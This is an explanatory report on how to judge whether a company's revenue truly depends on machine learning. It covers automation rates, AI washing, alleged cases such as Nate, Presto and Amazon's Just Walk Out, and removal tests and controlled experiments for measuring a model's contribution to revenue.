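# How to judge whether an AI company's revenue depends on machine learning

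## What is being claimed when a company says it sells AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad label for software that does things people associate with thinking, such as reading a document or answering a question. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. Companies use the AI label more loosely than engineers do. Some sell the output of a machine-learning model, others sell ordinary software or the labour of people the customer never sees, and a few have hardly any real sales.

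Complaints about companies' loose use of the AI label are older than the current boom. Gartner (2017), a technology research and advisory firm, reported that more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI in their products, and warned that the lack of real differences between them was confusing buyers. In *Most ‘AI’ Companies Are Not AI Companies*, the venture capitalist Janmohamed (2018) said he would bet that the vast majority of any 100 technology startups picked at random were calling themselves AI companies or at least heavily emphasizing AI in their pitch.

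### Written rules and learned models

Google's introductory course on machine learning describes it as using data to train software, called a model, to make predictions or produce new content. In the older approach, a programmer writes down what the software should do in each case. Spam filtering is a convenient example because programmers have done it both ways, and one programmer published figures for each.

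A rule-based spam filter is a list of conditions. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that a single condition, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly treated as spam). He spent about six months writing software that looked for such features, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter filters blocked more legitimate mail.

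Then he tried learning from data. He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, already sorted, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each pile. From those counts the program calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. Apart from some small adjustments, the formula is:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in spam and B the number of spam messages, while g and G are the same counts for legitimate mail. The 2 is a deliberate bias against blocking good messages. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from one half and combines them by Bayes' rule:

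P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

The filter counts a message as spam if P, the probability that it is spam, is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" indicated spam with a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" with 0.99, so a message containing both, with no other evidence, had a probability of 0.9997. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in every 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

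Graham's spam filter used counts from sorted mail to determine which words indicate spam, so Graham did not choose them himself. One of the strongest signs turned out to be "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, which few people would think to write a rule about. When spammers change their spelling, counting the words in newly sorted mail updates the filter without anyone rewriting the program.

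The figures come from one man's inbox, and the comparison somewhat favors the learned filter, since Graham gave no score for the fuller set of rules he had spent six months on. Even so, one line of code caught four-fifths of the spam. A company that sold that line of code would be selling something useful, and Gartner advised vendors to use the simplest approach that works. Janmohamed's example of a false AI company sells software that uses pre-programmed rules to pick the best time to send marketing emails. He granted that such products may be valuable and objected only to calling them AI.

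His own test for real AI was that the system gets smarter as it analyses more data. That seems too strict. If Graham had trained his filter once and never updated it, it would have failed the test, even though its behaviour came from data. A more workable idea is the *machine-learning core*, the part of a product whose behaviour was learned from data and which produces what the customer pays for. Asking about that core also avoids arguing over what counts as AI, a term whose meaning changes over time. In 2002 Graham wondered how far he could automate the job "short of AI", but a company selling his filter today could easily call it AI.

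### Revenue, margin and run rate

Revenue is the money a company brings in from selling its products or services, before subtracting any costs. Gross profit is what remains after subtracting the direct costs of producing what it sold, and *gross margin* is gross profit as a share of revenue. A company with $10 million of revenue and $4 million of direct costs has a gross margin of 60%. Marketing and research into new products are subtracted later, so they do not affect gross margin. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) uses "gross margin" for the dollar amount, but people who analyse technology companies usually mean the percentage. For an AI product, one of the direct costs is *inference cost*, the computing cost of running a trained model to serve customers.

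*Annualised revenue*, or run-rate revenue, is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Companies usually multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Willison (2026) quotes this description from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

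The gap between a run rate and revenue can be large. Anthropic announced a run rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which cites the company's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Six months at the May rate would have come to $23.5 billion. The run rate and the revenue figure can both be right, because sales were growing very fast and the $47 billion projected a year's revenue at May's pace.

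### Four claims in one sentence

A company that says it sells AI may be claiming any of four things, and listeners often take them all together:

1. **The product contains a model.** Some component of the software learned its behaviour from data.
2. **The model does the work.** That component produces what the customer receives, with little help from people or fixed rules.
3. **Customers pay because of the model.** If the company took the model out and put a sensible substitute in its place, it would lose revenue.
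4. **The revenue exists.** Genuine customers have bought the product for the amounts the company reports.

An invented company, Ledgerleaf, shows how these can differ. It charges small firms for entering their invoices into their accounts. It calls itself an AI bookkeeper and reports $10 million of revenue a year.

Suppose Ledgerleaf's software uses a small trained model to detect an invoice's language, and back-office clerks then type in all the figures. The product contains a model, but clerks do almost all the work.

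Suppose instead that Ledgerleaf has trained a model that reads the figures itself, and the clerks correct only the occasional mistake. But customers subscribe because Ledgerleaf also files their tax returns. If the clerks went back to reading the figures, customers would pay the same price and hardly notice, so the third claim is false.

Or suppose customers do come to Ledgerleaf for the model, because it returns their accounts in minutes, and would leave without it. Together they pay $2 million a year. The other $8 million of reported revenue comes from a partner company, which "subscribed" using $8 million that Ledgerleaf had first sent it. Most of the reported revenue is fictitious, even though every genuine customer pays because of the model.

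The fourth claim can also be true when the first three are false. If Ledgerleaf had no model and clerks did all the work, it could still collect $10 million from satisfied customers, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the sales figure.

The third claim is about what the model itself contributes. If a customer signs up because an advertisement promised AI, but clerks do the typing, the claim is false, even though the AI label brought in the sale.

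Companies make the third claim hard to check when they bundle AI features with other products. S&P Global (2021), in a survey of the AI industry, reported that the business-software company Salesforce charged some customers extra for Einstein, its set of AI features, and included it as standard for others. If customers pay extra for a feature, that is at least direct evidence that some of them value it, but revenue from a bundled feature doesn't appear separately in the accounts.

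The following sections examine these claims in order, covering what performs the work inside the product, how much revenue the company would lose without the model, what can be learned from its costs, and whether the revenue is real. Whether customers benefit from the product is a separate question, since people sometimes pay for things that do not help them.

### Selling a model and building one into another business

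Some companies, such as Anthropic, sell a model's output directly. Customers pay to use Claude, and without the model Anthropic would have almost nothing to sell. For such a company, the first three claims are nearly self-evident, and the useful questions are about costs and how long the revenue will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year.

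Other companies can depend heavily on machine learning while selling something that nobody would call AI. Google's advertisers, for example, pay to reach people who might buy their products. S&P Global judged in 2021 that Google's advertising business "couldn't really function" without machine learning in areas such as the tool that selects keywords for advertisers, but that this hardly made Google a pure AI company. S&P Global was asking why no large business devoted to selling AI to other companies had yet emerged. Anthropic's sales have since made that question out of date, but the observation about Google still holds.

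A company can also come to depend on machine learning late. Facebook, which S&P Global called hugely dependent on AI, launched in 2004 and had already built a large business when it began using algorithms on its news feed in 2011. Its revenue before 2011 doesn't show what it would earn today without machine learning, because its users, advertisers and competitors have all changed since then.

A company's name is a poor guide to whether its revenue depends on machine learning. S&P Global described SAS Institute, a software company with revenue of $3.1 billion in 2019, as having used machine learning for more than 40 years while being rather reluctant to call itself an AI company. C3.ai took "AI" as its stock symbol when it went public in December 2020, and a few months later investors valued it at about $13 billion on annual revenue of less than $200 million. C3.ai's products may have depended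 on machine learning as much as SAS's, or more, but investors couldn't tell from the symbol.

### AI washing

*AI washing* means overstating or misrepresenting the role or ability of AI in a product or business. *AI Washing* (2026), a piece by the trademark lawyers Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, defines it similarly. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making false or misleading statements about a product's environmental benefits. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, from the American environmental group NRDC, the student Jay Westerveld coined that term in a 1986 essay after a hotel in Fiji asked him to reuse his towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money. Gartner used "AI washing" in July 2017, explicitly comparing it to greenwashing, though some accounts date the term to 2019.

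AI washing is harder for outsiders to catch than greenwashing. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, points out that auditors and certifiers can check environmental claims from outside the company, but checking a claim about AI takes technical expertise and access to the company's internal systems, which customers and investors rarely have.

Elsayed also sorts AI washing into types, several of which match the claims above. The first claim is false when a company rebrands a workflow of fixed rules as "AI-powered". The second is false when a company advertises a service as fully autonomous but people do part of the work. If a company adds a basic ready-made model that changes no outcomes, the first claim is true but the second and third are false. None of her types covers invented sales, an older fraud that any company can commit, although an AI story may make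 the numbers easier to believe.

In 2026 the term "AI washing" also came to mean blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February that some companies were doing this, though he added that AI was also displacing some workers. The research firm Forrester, quoted in HRD's *Are you guilty of 'AI washing'?*, applied the term to companies that attribute financially motivated cuts to AI they have not yet put in place. Because this newer meaning has no bearing on what a company sells, the rest of this report uses the term only in its older sense.

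Even in the older sense, "AI washing" covers conduct that varies widely in seriousness. If Ledgerleaf tells investors that no human touches an invoice when forty clerks type them in, it has made a false statement of fact that anyone who visits the office can disprove. If it advertises "intelligent bookkeeping for the modern firm", it has claimed little that could be disproved. Advertising lawyers call this puffery, a boast too vague for a sensible buyer to rely on. Companies may have less room for puffery than they once did. According to *AI Washing and the Law*, from the American advertising self-regulation body BBB National Programs, AI claims that people once dismissed as puffery are now a priority for regulators and litigators.

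A founder can also be honestly over-optimistic. Ledgerleaf's founder might predict, with decent reasons, that the model will handle 95% of invoices within a year, and then reach only 60%. Elsayed, citing earlier research, accepts that advertising one's innovations is not inherently deceptive and can be a reasonable way to show where a company is heading. Whether the founder lied depends on what she knew when she spoke, which outsiders can seldom see. Her intent doesn't change how much the revenue depends on the model, which handles 60% of invoices whether or not the forecast was sincere. But if she presents the 95% figure as an achievement after the results come in, she is making a false statement.

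## What does the work inside the product: models, rules or people

A Ledgerleaf customer photographs a plumber's invoice and uploads it. Later, the supplier's name, the date, the total and the tax appear in her accounts. To produce that entry, Ledgerleaf had to turn the photograph into text, identify which of several numbers was the total, and file the payment under "repairs". For any of these steps, it could have used fixed rules, a model it trained itself, a *rented model* (one that another company owns and Ledgerleaf uses for a fee, usually charged by volume) or a clerk. Most real products use a mix of these, and the finished entry looks the same whichever was used.

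### Signs from outside and checks from inside

If the product uses rules to read invoices, a programmer has written something like "find the word Total and take the number to its right". That works until a supplier writes "Amount due" or puts the number underneath. A customer can test for rules by changing one thing about an invoice at a time, because rules tend to work perfectly until a change breaks them, then fail completely and in the same way every time.

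Another quick test is to send the same invoice twice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Intelligent Is Your AI?*, most algorithms are static and always return the same output for the same input. But the test can mislead, because a trained model also gives identical output if its makers have switched off the randomness, and a rule-based program can vary its wording at random to seem less mechanical.

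How a product looks is weak evidence too. Investors are suing Oddity Tech, a beauty and wellness company, for allegedly overstating its AI. Bloomberg Industry Group's *AI Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026) recounts that a short seller (an investor who profits if the share price falls) had described the technology as a basic questionnaire. Even if the description is accurate, either a fixed table or a trained model could turn the answers into a recommendation, and someone would have to read the code to find out which.

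If Ledgerleaf has trained its own model, the product should handle layouts that nobody planned for, and its mistakes should be plausible, such as reading a smudged 7 as a 1. Current models read crumpled, handwritten or sideways invoices well, so success on such inputs no longer suggests that a person is reading them, though some years ago a person probably was. Job advertisements for machine-learning engineers show that a company is trying to build a model, but not that it has a working one.

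An insider can check for the training data, the model's weights, and the log of its output before anyone edited it. The most direct check is to cut the product's connection to the clerks and run a few hundred old invoices through it again.

Business software companies often publish a list of the outside firms that handle customers' data, partly because European privacy law requires disclosure. If a company rents a model, the list may name the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer's name on Ledgerleaf's list shows that Ledgerleaf sends it some data, but perhaps only for its help-desk chatbot. A company can also use a developer's model without listing the developer. For example, if it rents Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the list may name only Amazon. Asking the product which model it runs on is even less reliable, because models often get their own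 names wrong.

The model bill is much better evidence, but only insiders see it. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If Ledgerleaf processes 100,000 invoices a month at about 2,000 tokens each, the bill should cover about 200 million tokens. If it covers only 5 million, the rented model processed about 2,500 invoices. Something else processed the other 97.5%, possibly a small model of Ledgerleaf's own, so the inspector still needs the logs.

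Response time is the most obvious sign of hidden labour, because people work more slowly than software. Nobody can type in an invoice in two seconds, so an answer that quick came from software. A slow answer could come from a person or from software, because some models take minutes on a hard request and some programs process requests in batches. A product may also confirm a request instantly but take much longer to do the work.

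If invoices sent at noon come back in ten minutes but those sent on a Sunday night come back on Monday morning, clerks are probably processing them. A company with clerks in several time zones will not show this pattern. Typing errors, such as 1,594 for 1,549, also suggest a person. But clerks who correct a model's mistakes before the customer sees them make a weak model look strong and remove the evidence of its errors. Advertisements for data-entry staff also suggest manual work, though the company may want those people to prepare training examples.

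Outsiders who suspect hidden human labour tend to need an insider's help. In one American securities case, investors alleged that a company's technology "relied on manual computations" and needed 100 IT employees to maintain it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the court largely credited the allegations because employees had supported them as confidential witnesses.

### The automation rate

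The *automation rate* is the share of tasks a product completes without a person doing or correcting the work. Calculating it requires a log that records whether a person did or changed anything on each task before the customer got the result.

Take a shopping app that places orders on its users' behalf. In one week its log covers 1,000 orders:

| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| Software placed the order and nobody touched it | 300 |
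| Software filled in the order and a person corrected it | 500 |
| A person placed the order by hand | 200 |

The automation rate is 300 out of 1,000 orders, or 30%. The company could still tell investors "Our AI handles 80% of orders" by counting all 800 orders the software worked on (300 plus 500). That claim would be defensible, depending on what "handles" means.

Counting individual fields instead of whole orders gives an even higher number. Suppose each order has ten fields, such as size, colour and postcode, and each of the 500 corrected orders had one wrong field. In that case, the software filled in 8,000 fields and got 7,500 right, so the company could advertise an accuracy of about 94%.

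The higher figures are still useful. If a correction takes half a minute and a manual order takes three minutes, people spend 250 minutes on corrections and 600 on manual orders. The total is 850 minutes, compared with 3,000 if they placed every order by hand. The software saves about 72% of the labour, which the 30% figure badly understates. But an investor who hears "80%" will probably imagine that no one touched 800 of the orders, and that the business can grow tenfold while hiring few people. At ten times the volume, this app would need ten times as much labour for corrections and manual orders.

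If the company stopped correcting mistakes, its automation rate would jump from 30% to 80% overnight, and 500 customers would get the wrong shoes. Anyone who asks for the automation rate should therefore ask for the error rate too. The automation rate also counts learned models and fixed rules alike as software, so a rule-based program that placed the same 300 orders would score the same 30%.

People can also disagree about what counts as human involvement. The chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, said that its cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Investors sued, and the defendants did not dispute that humans had a part in operating the cars. According to Alston & Bird, a federal court in Michigan let claims over that statement proceed because a reasonable investor could plausibly take it to mean that the cars had no human input at all, not just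 no safety driver. The court dismissed claims over other statements, including that the cars were "fully driverless", which is at least literally true of a car with nobody at the wheel.

### When people are a normal part of the process

Machine learning usually depends on people at some stage. In labelling, people mark the right answers on a set of examples, and the model learns from them. Graham's spam filter, for instance, learned from about 8,000 messages that somebody had already sorted. After launch, a careful company has staff check a sample of the results and handle cases where the model's confidence is low. A bank may want someone to approve every large payment, however good its model is.

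An analyst can distinguish quality checks from hidden labour by asking what would happen if the reviewers stopped work for a week. If Ledgerleaf's clerks check 2% of invoices the day after delivery, customers would notice nothing, although the model might slowly become less accurate as suppliers changed their layouts. If the clerks correct most invoices before delivery, the service would immediately stop or start delivering many errors.

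How people's share of the work changes over time also matters. A new product can honestly start with people doing almost everything. Designers call this a "Wizard of Oz" test, and it is a sensible way to learn whether anyone wants the product before spending money on a model. It becomes deceptive when the company tells customers or investors that the software already works. If people's share of the work is the same after two years of corrections, the corrections are probably not improving the model much.

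A clerk who corrects a model's output can be doing the product's work and training the model at the same time, because the correction can later be used as a training example. A company's claim that "our staff are training the AI" may therefore be true even if those staff are also doing nearly all the work.

### Nate

Nate was a shopping app that Albert Saniger founded in 2018. A user who found sneakers on any shop's website would tap "buy" once, and the app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Nate charged $1 per transaction, according to The Information's *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022). In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors charged him with crimes over the same conduct. Most of the details below are allegations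 from those two cases, and Saniger denies the criminal charges.

The fullest account is in the SEC's *Complaint* (2025). When Saniger was first raising money, he told one investor that Nate processed purchases with neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, and took 10 seconds on average. Another investor rightly asked him how often the app was failing and a person had to step in. Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 that the app's success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for Nate's target audiences and the sites they used most.

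He said the figure covered "the automation piece only" and left out problems such as failed credit cards and out-of-stock items. The lower range also assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Conditions like these can change an automation rate considerably because they change which orders count. But they can't do much to justify Nate's figure if the SEC is right that people, including contract workers overseas, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. The two investors each put in $4 million within five weeks of his reply.

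Nate opened the app to the public that July and raised about $34 million more in the first half of 2021. It told investors that its neural networks could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". The funding round closed in June 2021. On 11 June, an employee who worked on automation messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

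In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders. Nate had a dashboard that displayed the rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the figure secret, calling the data a "trade secret". So most of Nate's own staff could not have made the insider's check either.

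Response time is the easiest sign of hidden labour to observe, but Nate allegedly manipulated it for investors who tested the product. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. The Information reported that workers sometimes placed ordinary customers' orders hours after the customers had clicked the buy button. An investor might have learned more by ordering something from a friend's account and comparing the time of the tap with the time on the shop's confirmation.

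A natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate's workforce there with a backlog of purchases. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that Nate then set up another call centre in Romania. A company would not respond to a data-centre outage by hiring clerks in a second country, so the move was some evidence that people were processing the purchases, though customers saw only the delay.

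In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday season, Saniger had his engineers build bots to place some of the orders, although he had earlier assured investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots". The bots raised the automation rate, and the SEC accepts that a significant portion of orders then went through without manual work. But each bot worked only on particular websites, and Saniger had told investors that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. Nate was now automating some of its orders, but its claim about AI was allegedly still false.

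Nate did have some AI. According to prosecutors, Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired a team of data scientists to develop it, so an outsider looking at Nate's hiring would have taken it for a machine-learning company. But the technology never completed purchases consistently.

In June 2022, The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for a significant portion of Nate's 2021 transactions, citing two people with direct knowledge of the company. That is a milder claim than an automation rate of zero, but the reporter had only a few sources, while the government later had the company's internal messages. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* quotes Saniger's response from the case documents. He said Nate used people only for payments risk, data labelling, training and finishing purchases in certain "edge cases". Each of those is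 a normal use of people, so the dispute is about how many orders they were placing, which the dashboard would have shown.

Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Nisli points out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the SEC does not routinely review the materials private companies use to raise money, so a fraud like this can go undetected until an investor or a whistleblower comes forward.

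Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The American law firm Quinn Emanuel calls his case the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. It wrote that pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and that the court had set a status conference for 5 November. No report of what happened at the conference seems to have appeared by early December, and no court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

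### Presto and Just Walk Out

Nate is an extreme case. People often mention the British app-building company Builder.ai alongside it, but the larger question about Builder.ai is whether its reported revenue existed. In two better-known products, models did part of the work, and the dispute was over how much.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about the system. At first, the units in restaurants ran on speech recognition that another company owned and operated, while Presto described the technology as its own. Presto later installed a version it had developed and claimed that this eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

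Bloomberg reported in December 2023, based on Presto's own filings, that workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto also advertised that more than 95% of orders needed no help from restaurant staff. Both figures can be right, because the remote workers aren't restaurant staff. A restaurant owner who wants to free up an employee may not care whether a model or a remote worker takes the order, but an investor should, because each new restaurant adds work for the remote workers.

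Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to identify what shoppers pick up, so they can leave without stopping at a till. In 2024 The Information reported that workers in India were reviewing a large share of purchases. According to one source, they reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 in 2022, against Amazon's internal target of 50. The story spread in a stronger form. Combs, for instance, writes that thousands of contract workers in India "actually powered" the stores and routinely stepped in to make the checkout work, but doesn't give Amazon's side.

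Amazon called the reports inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labeled video to train the system and did not watch shoppers live. According to the company, they validated purchases only in a small minority of visits, when the system could not identify with confidence what someone had taken.

The two accounts may partly refer to different kinds of review. A worker who labels a video clip the next day to improve the model is helping to train it, which doesn't affect the automation rate. But if a worker decides what goes on the receipt before Amazon charges the shopper, that shopping trip was not automated. The figure of 700 in 1,000 could include both kinds of review. It comes from an unnamed source, and Amazon gave no number for its "small minority", so the stores' automation rate remains unknown. Still, the models did a good deal of the work by either account, so "humans in India watching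 you shop" is a poor description of the system.

### How many "AI startups" had any AI

For its 2019 report *The State of AI*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 European startups, in 13 countries, that people classed as AI companies. In about 40% of cases, it found no evidence that AI was material to what the company offered.

MMC noted that in many cases other people had applied the AI label. Websites that collect data on startups sort them into categories, and a company could be listed under "AI" without having claimed to be an AI company. The 40% therefore isn't a rate of AI washing.

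MIT Sloan Management Review also overstated the finding when it reported that 40% of Europe's AI startups "did not use any AI at all". MMC's claim was weaker. Its 40% would include the version of Ledgerleaf that uses a model only to detect an invoice's language, because that model is immaterial to the service. MMC's method could also count companies as AI companies when they weren't. A company like Nate, with data scientists on staff and a convincing account of its neural networks, could easily have passed an outside review.

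The figure is out of date for today's startups. In 2019, a startup that wanted a capable model often had to gather data and train one. Now it can pay to use another company's model and have it working in an afternoon. A new count would probably find far fewer companies without AI, and many more that rely on someone else's.

### Whether a company built on a rented model is an AI company

Sceptics call these companies "wrappers", meaning a thin layer of ordinary software around another firm's model. If Ledgerleaf sends every invoice to Claude and files the answer, Anthropic did the difficult part. A rival can rent the same model, and Anthropic can raise its prices or start a bookkeeping service. Ledgerleaf would also fail Janmohamed's test, that an AI system should get smarter as it analyses more data, unless it used its customers' corrections.

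On the other side, a company that rents its model can still be an AI company, because the customer pays to have her invoices read and a learned model reads them. Renting may also be the better engineering decision, since a small bookkeeping company is unlikely to train a model as good as the ones it can rent. There is usually more to the product than the label "wrapper" suggests. Someone at Ledgerleaf has to choose the model, write its instructions, check its totals against the tax rules and decide which invoices a person should see.

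The second view is more convincing on whether revenue depends on machine learning, because a product can have machine learning at its core even if the seller doesn't own the model. If Ledgerleaf rents a model to read every invoice, it depends on machine learning far more than a rival that trained its own language detector and has clerks do the rest. The sceptics' points are mostly about how much of the money Ledgerleaf will keep, and for how long.

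Ownership affects what a company may truthfully claim. Quinn Emanuel compare the AI cases with Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million by promoting its own analyser. The SEC alleged that Theranos ran most samples on modified versions of machines that anyone could buy. Machines still ran the tests, just as Presto's early orders still went through speech recognition, but investors thought they were buying a share of the invention. A company that rents its model can call its product AI, but it can call the product "proprietary" only if some other part of it justifies the word.

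## Testing how much revenue would be lost without the model

A product can have a learned model at its core and still earn its seller nearly as much money without it. *What Makes an AI Company?* (Saloi, 2025) proposed asking whether a company would still function well, attract users and keep its revenue growing at a similar rate if its core AI component were removed. Saloi's example of a company that needed its AI was Cursor, at the time a code editor whose AI features wrote and explained code. Without those features, Cursor was just VS Code, a free editor from Microsoft. Ride-hailing companies use machine learning to set prices and position drivers, but Saloi argued that they could carry on without it by sending the nearest car and setting prices by fixed rules.

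Both verdicts are plausible, but Saloi replaced ride-hailing's models with fixed rules and Cursor's with nothing. Without any matching software, a ride-hailing company couldn't send anyone a car. If Cursor had switched to slightly worse models, many programmers would probably have stayed. A service that "still functions" may also lose a tenth of its revenue because riders wait longer. A usable *removal test* therefore has to specify what replaces the model and estimate how much revenue would be lost.

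### The formula and the baseline

The substitute is called the *baseline*, and the test compares revenue with and without the model:

dependence = 1 − (revenue with the baseline ÷ revenue with the model)

A dependence of 0 means the company would earn as much with the baseline as with the model, and a dependence of 1 (100%) means it would earn nothing with the baseline. A negative result means the model is reducing the company's revenue.

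Suppose Ledgerleaf, the invented bookkeeping company, has a model that reads every invoice, and genuine customers pay it $10 million a year. Its revenue under four baselines might look like this:

| Baseline | Revenue with the baseline | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (customers can only store their photographs) | $1.0 million | 90% |
| Fixed rules that look for words such as "Total" | $6.0 million | 40% |
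| The model Ledgerleaf used two years ago | $9.0 million | 10% |
| A rival's model | $9.8 million | 2% |

The 40% loss comes closest to measuring dependence on machine learning, because fixed rules are the best software Ledgerleaf could use that doesn't learn from data. The 90% loss mostly shows that customers want somebody or something to read their invoices. The 2% loss shows that Ledgerleaf depends little on its particular model, which would help if it rents that model and the supplier raises the price.

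The removal test could also assume that clerks would do the model's work. If they worked fast enough, Ledgerleaf might keep all its revenue but pay far more in wages. The test would then give a dependence of 0% for a model that saves the company millions, so evaluators would also need to look at costs.

The answer also depends on how long the baseline stays in place and on what competitors do. Customers who have paid for a year in advance can't take their money elsewhere immediately. If only Ledgerleaf lost its model, its customers could move to rivals that still had one, but if every bookkeeping company lost its model, many customers would stay because they had no better option. The first case is usually the relevant one when judging a single company.

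Trials at a large online retailer show how much the baseline matters. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven uses of generative AI there. In one, shoppers who asked a question before buying got either an AI chatbot or an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, so 14% of sales with the chatbot depended on it (1 − 1/1.163). But it performed about as well as human agents, so the dependence was close to zero against that baseline.

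The gains were smaller where the retailer already had an adequate alternative. AI that interpreted shoppers' search queries raised sales by 2.9% over a standard machine-learning search with basic translation. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with little or no existing description, but made no measurable difference for products whose descriptions already had more than fifty words. AI-written titles for Google advertisements got 10.3% fewer clicks than the sellers' own titles. The trials took place in 2023 and 2024, and today's models would probably do better. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others consulted for it.

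A company's own history can mislead in the same way. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes how the holiday-rental company first used hand-written rules to choose which area of the map to search, then switched to a learned model, and later to a newer kind of learned model. Replacing the rules improved every reported measure more than the later upgrade did. An analyst who saw only the upgrade might have concluded that machine learning hardly mattered to that part of Airbnb's business.

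### Why the model's share may have no single value

The shares of a company's revenue that depend on machine learning and on other causes can add up to more than 100%. Ledgerleaf has nothing to sell without its model. Suppose it also reaches all its customers through a network of accountants, and no customer would find it otherwise. Removing either the model or the accountants would lose the whole $10 million, so 100% of the revenue depends on each, and the two shares add up to 200%.

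Economists have a standard way to divide the credit, the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much revenue each one brings when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. Ledgerleaf has two inputs and so two orders:

| Order | Added by the model | Added by the accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then accountants | $0 | $10 million |
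| Accountants, then model | $10 million | $0 |
| Average | $5 million | $5 million |

Each gets half. The method is fair in that it gives equally necessary inputs equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the inputs. If Ledgerleaf also needs its licence to file tax returns, and the analyst counts the licence separately, there are three indispensable inputs and the model's share falls to a third, although the business hasn't changed.

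Inputs can also partly overlap. In the retailer's trials, a chatbot that passed difficult questions to human agents raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human agents alone, although the second estimate was less certain. These figures imply that human agents alone raised sales by about 12%. The chatbot added about 16 points if the retailer introduced it first and 13 if it already had the agents, so its Shapley value was about 15 of the 25 points. *Creative4U* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model that chooses advertising images on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Compared with a simpler learning method, the model raised revenue per thousand views by 2.08% on its own, but by only 1.34% when another system re-ranked the images afterwards.

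The Shapley value is useful for sharing out credit or royalties, but the removal test is better for judging what a company stands to lose. If a supplier cut off Ledgerleaf's model, Ledgerleaf would lose $10 million, even though the Shapley value gives the model only half the credit.

### A controlled experiment, step by step

A company's accounts show its revenue with the model, but the company usually has to guess what it would earn with the baseline. The best way to measure baseline revenue is a *controlled experiment*, which assigns users at random to versions of a product. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the company can attribute a difference in sales to the version.

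Suppose an online shop wants to know what its recommendation model is worth compared with a plain list of bestsellers.

1. The shop chooses the baseline, the outcome and the length of the trial before it starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. Here the outcome is conversion, the share of users who buy something.
2. It decides how small a difference it wants to be able to detect, and works out how many users that requires.
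3. Software assigns each user to the model or the bestseller list at random, and keeps them there for the whole trial.
4. At the end, the shop compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including users who ignored the recommendations.

Suppose 2.00% of users buy with the bestseller list and 2.10% buy with the model. The model raises conversion by 5%, since 0.10 is 5% of 2.00. The dependence is 1 − 2.00/2.10, or about 4.8%, which is slightly lower because the loss is a share of the higher figure. If buyers in both groups spend the same on average, the shop would lose about 4.8% of its revenue by switching to the list.

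A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

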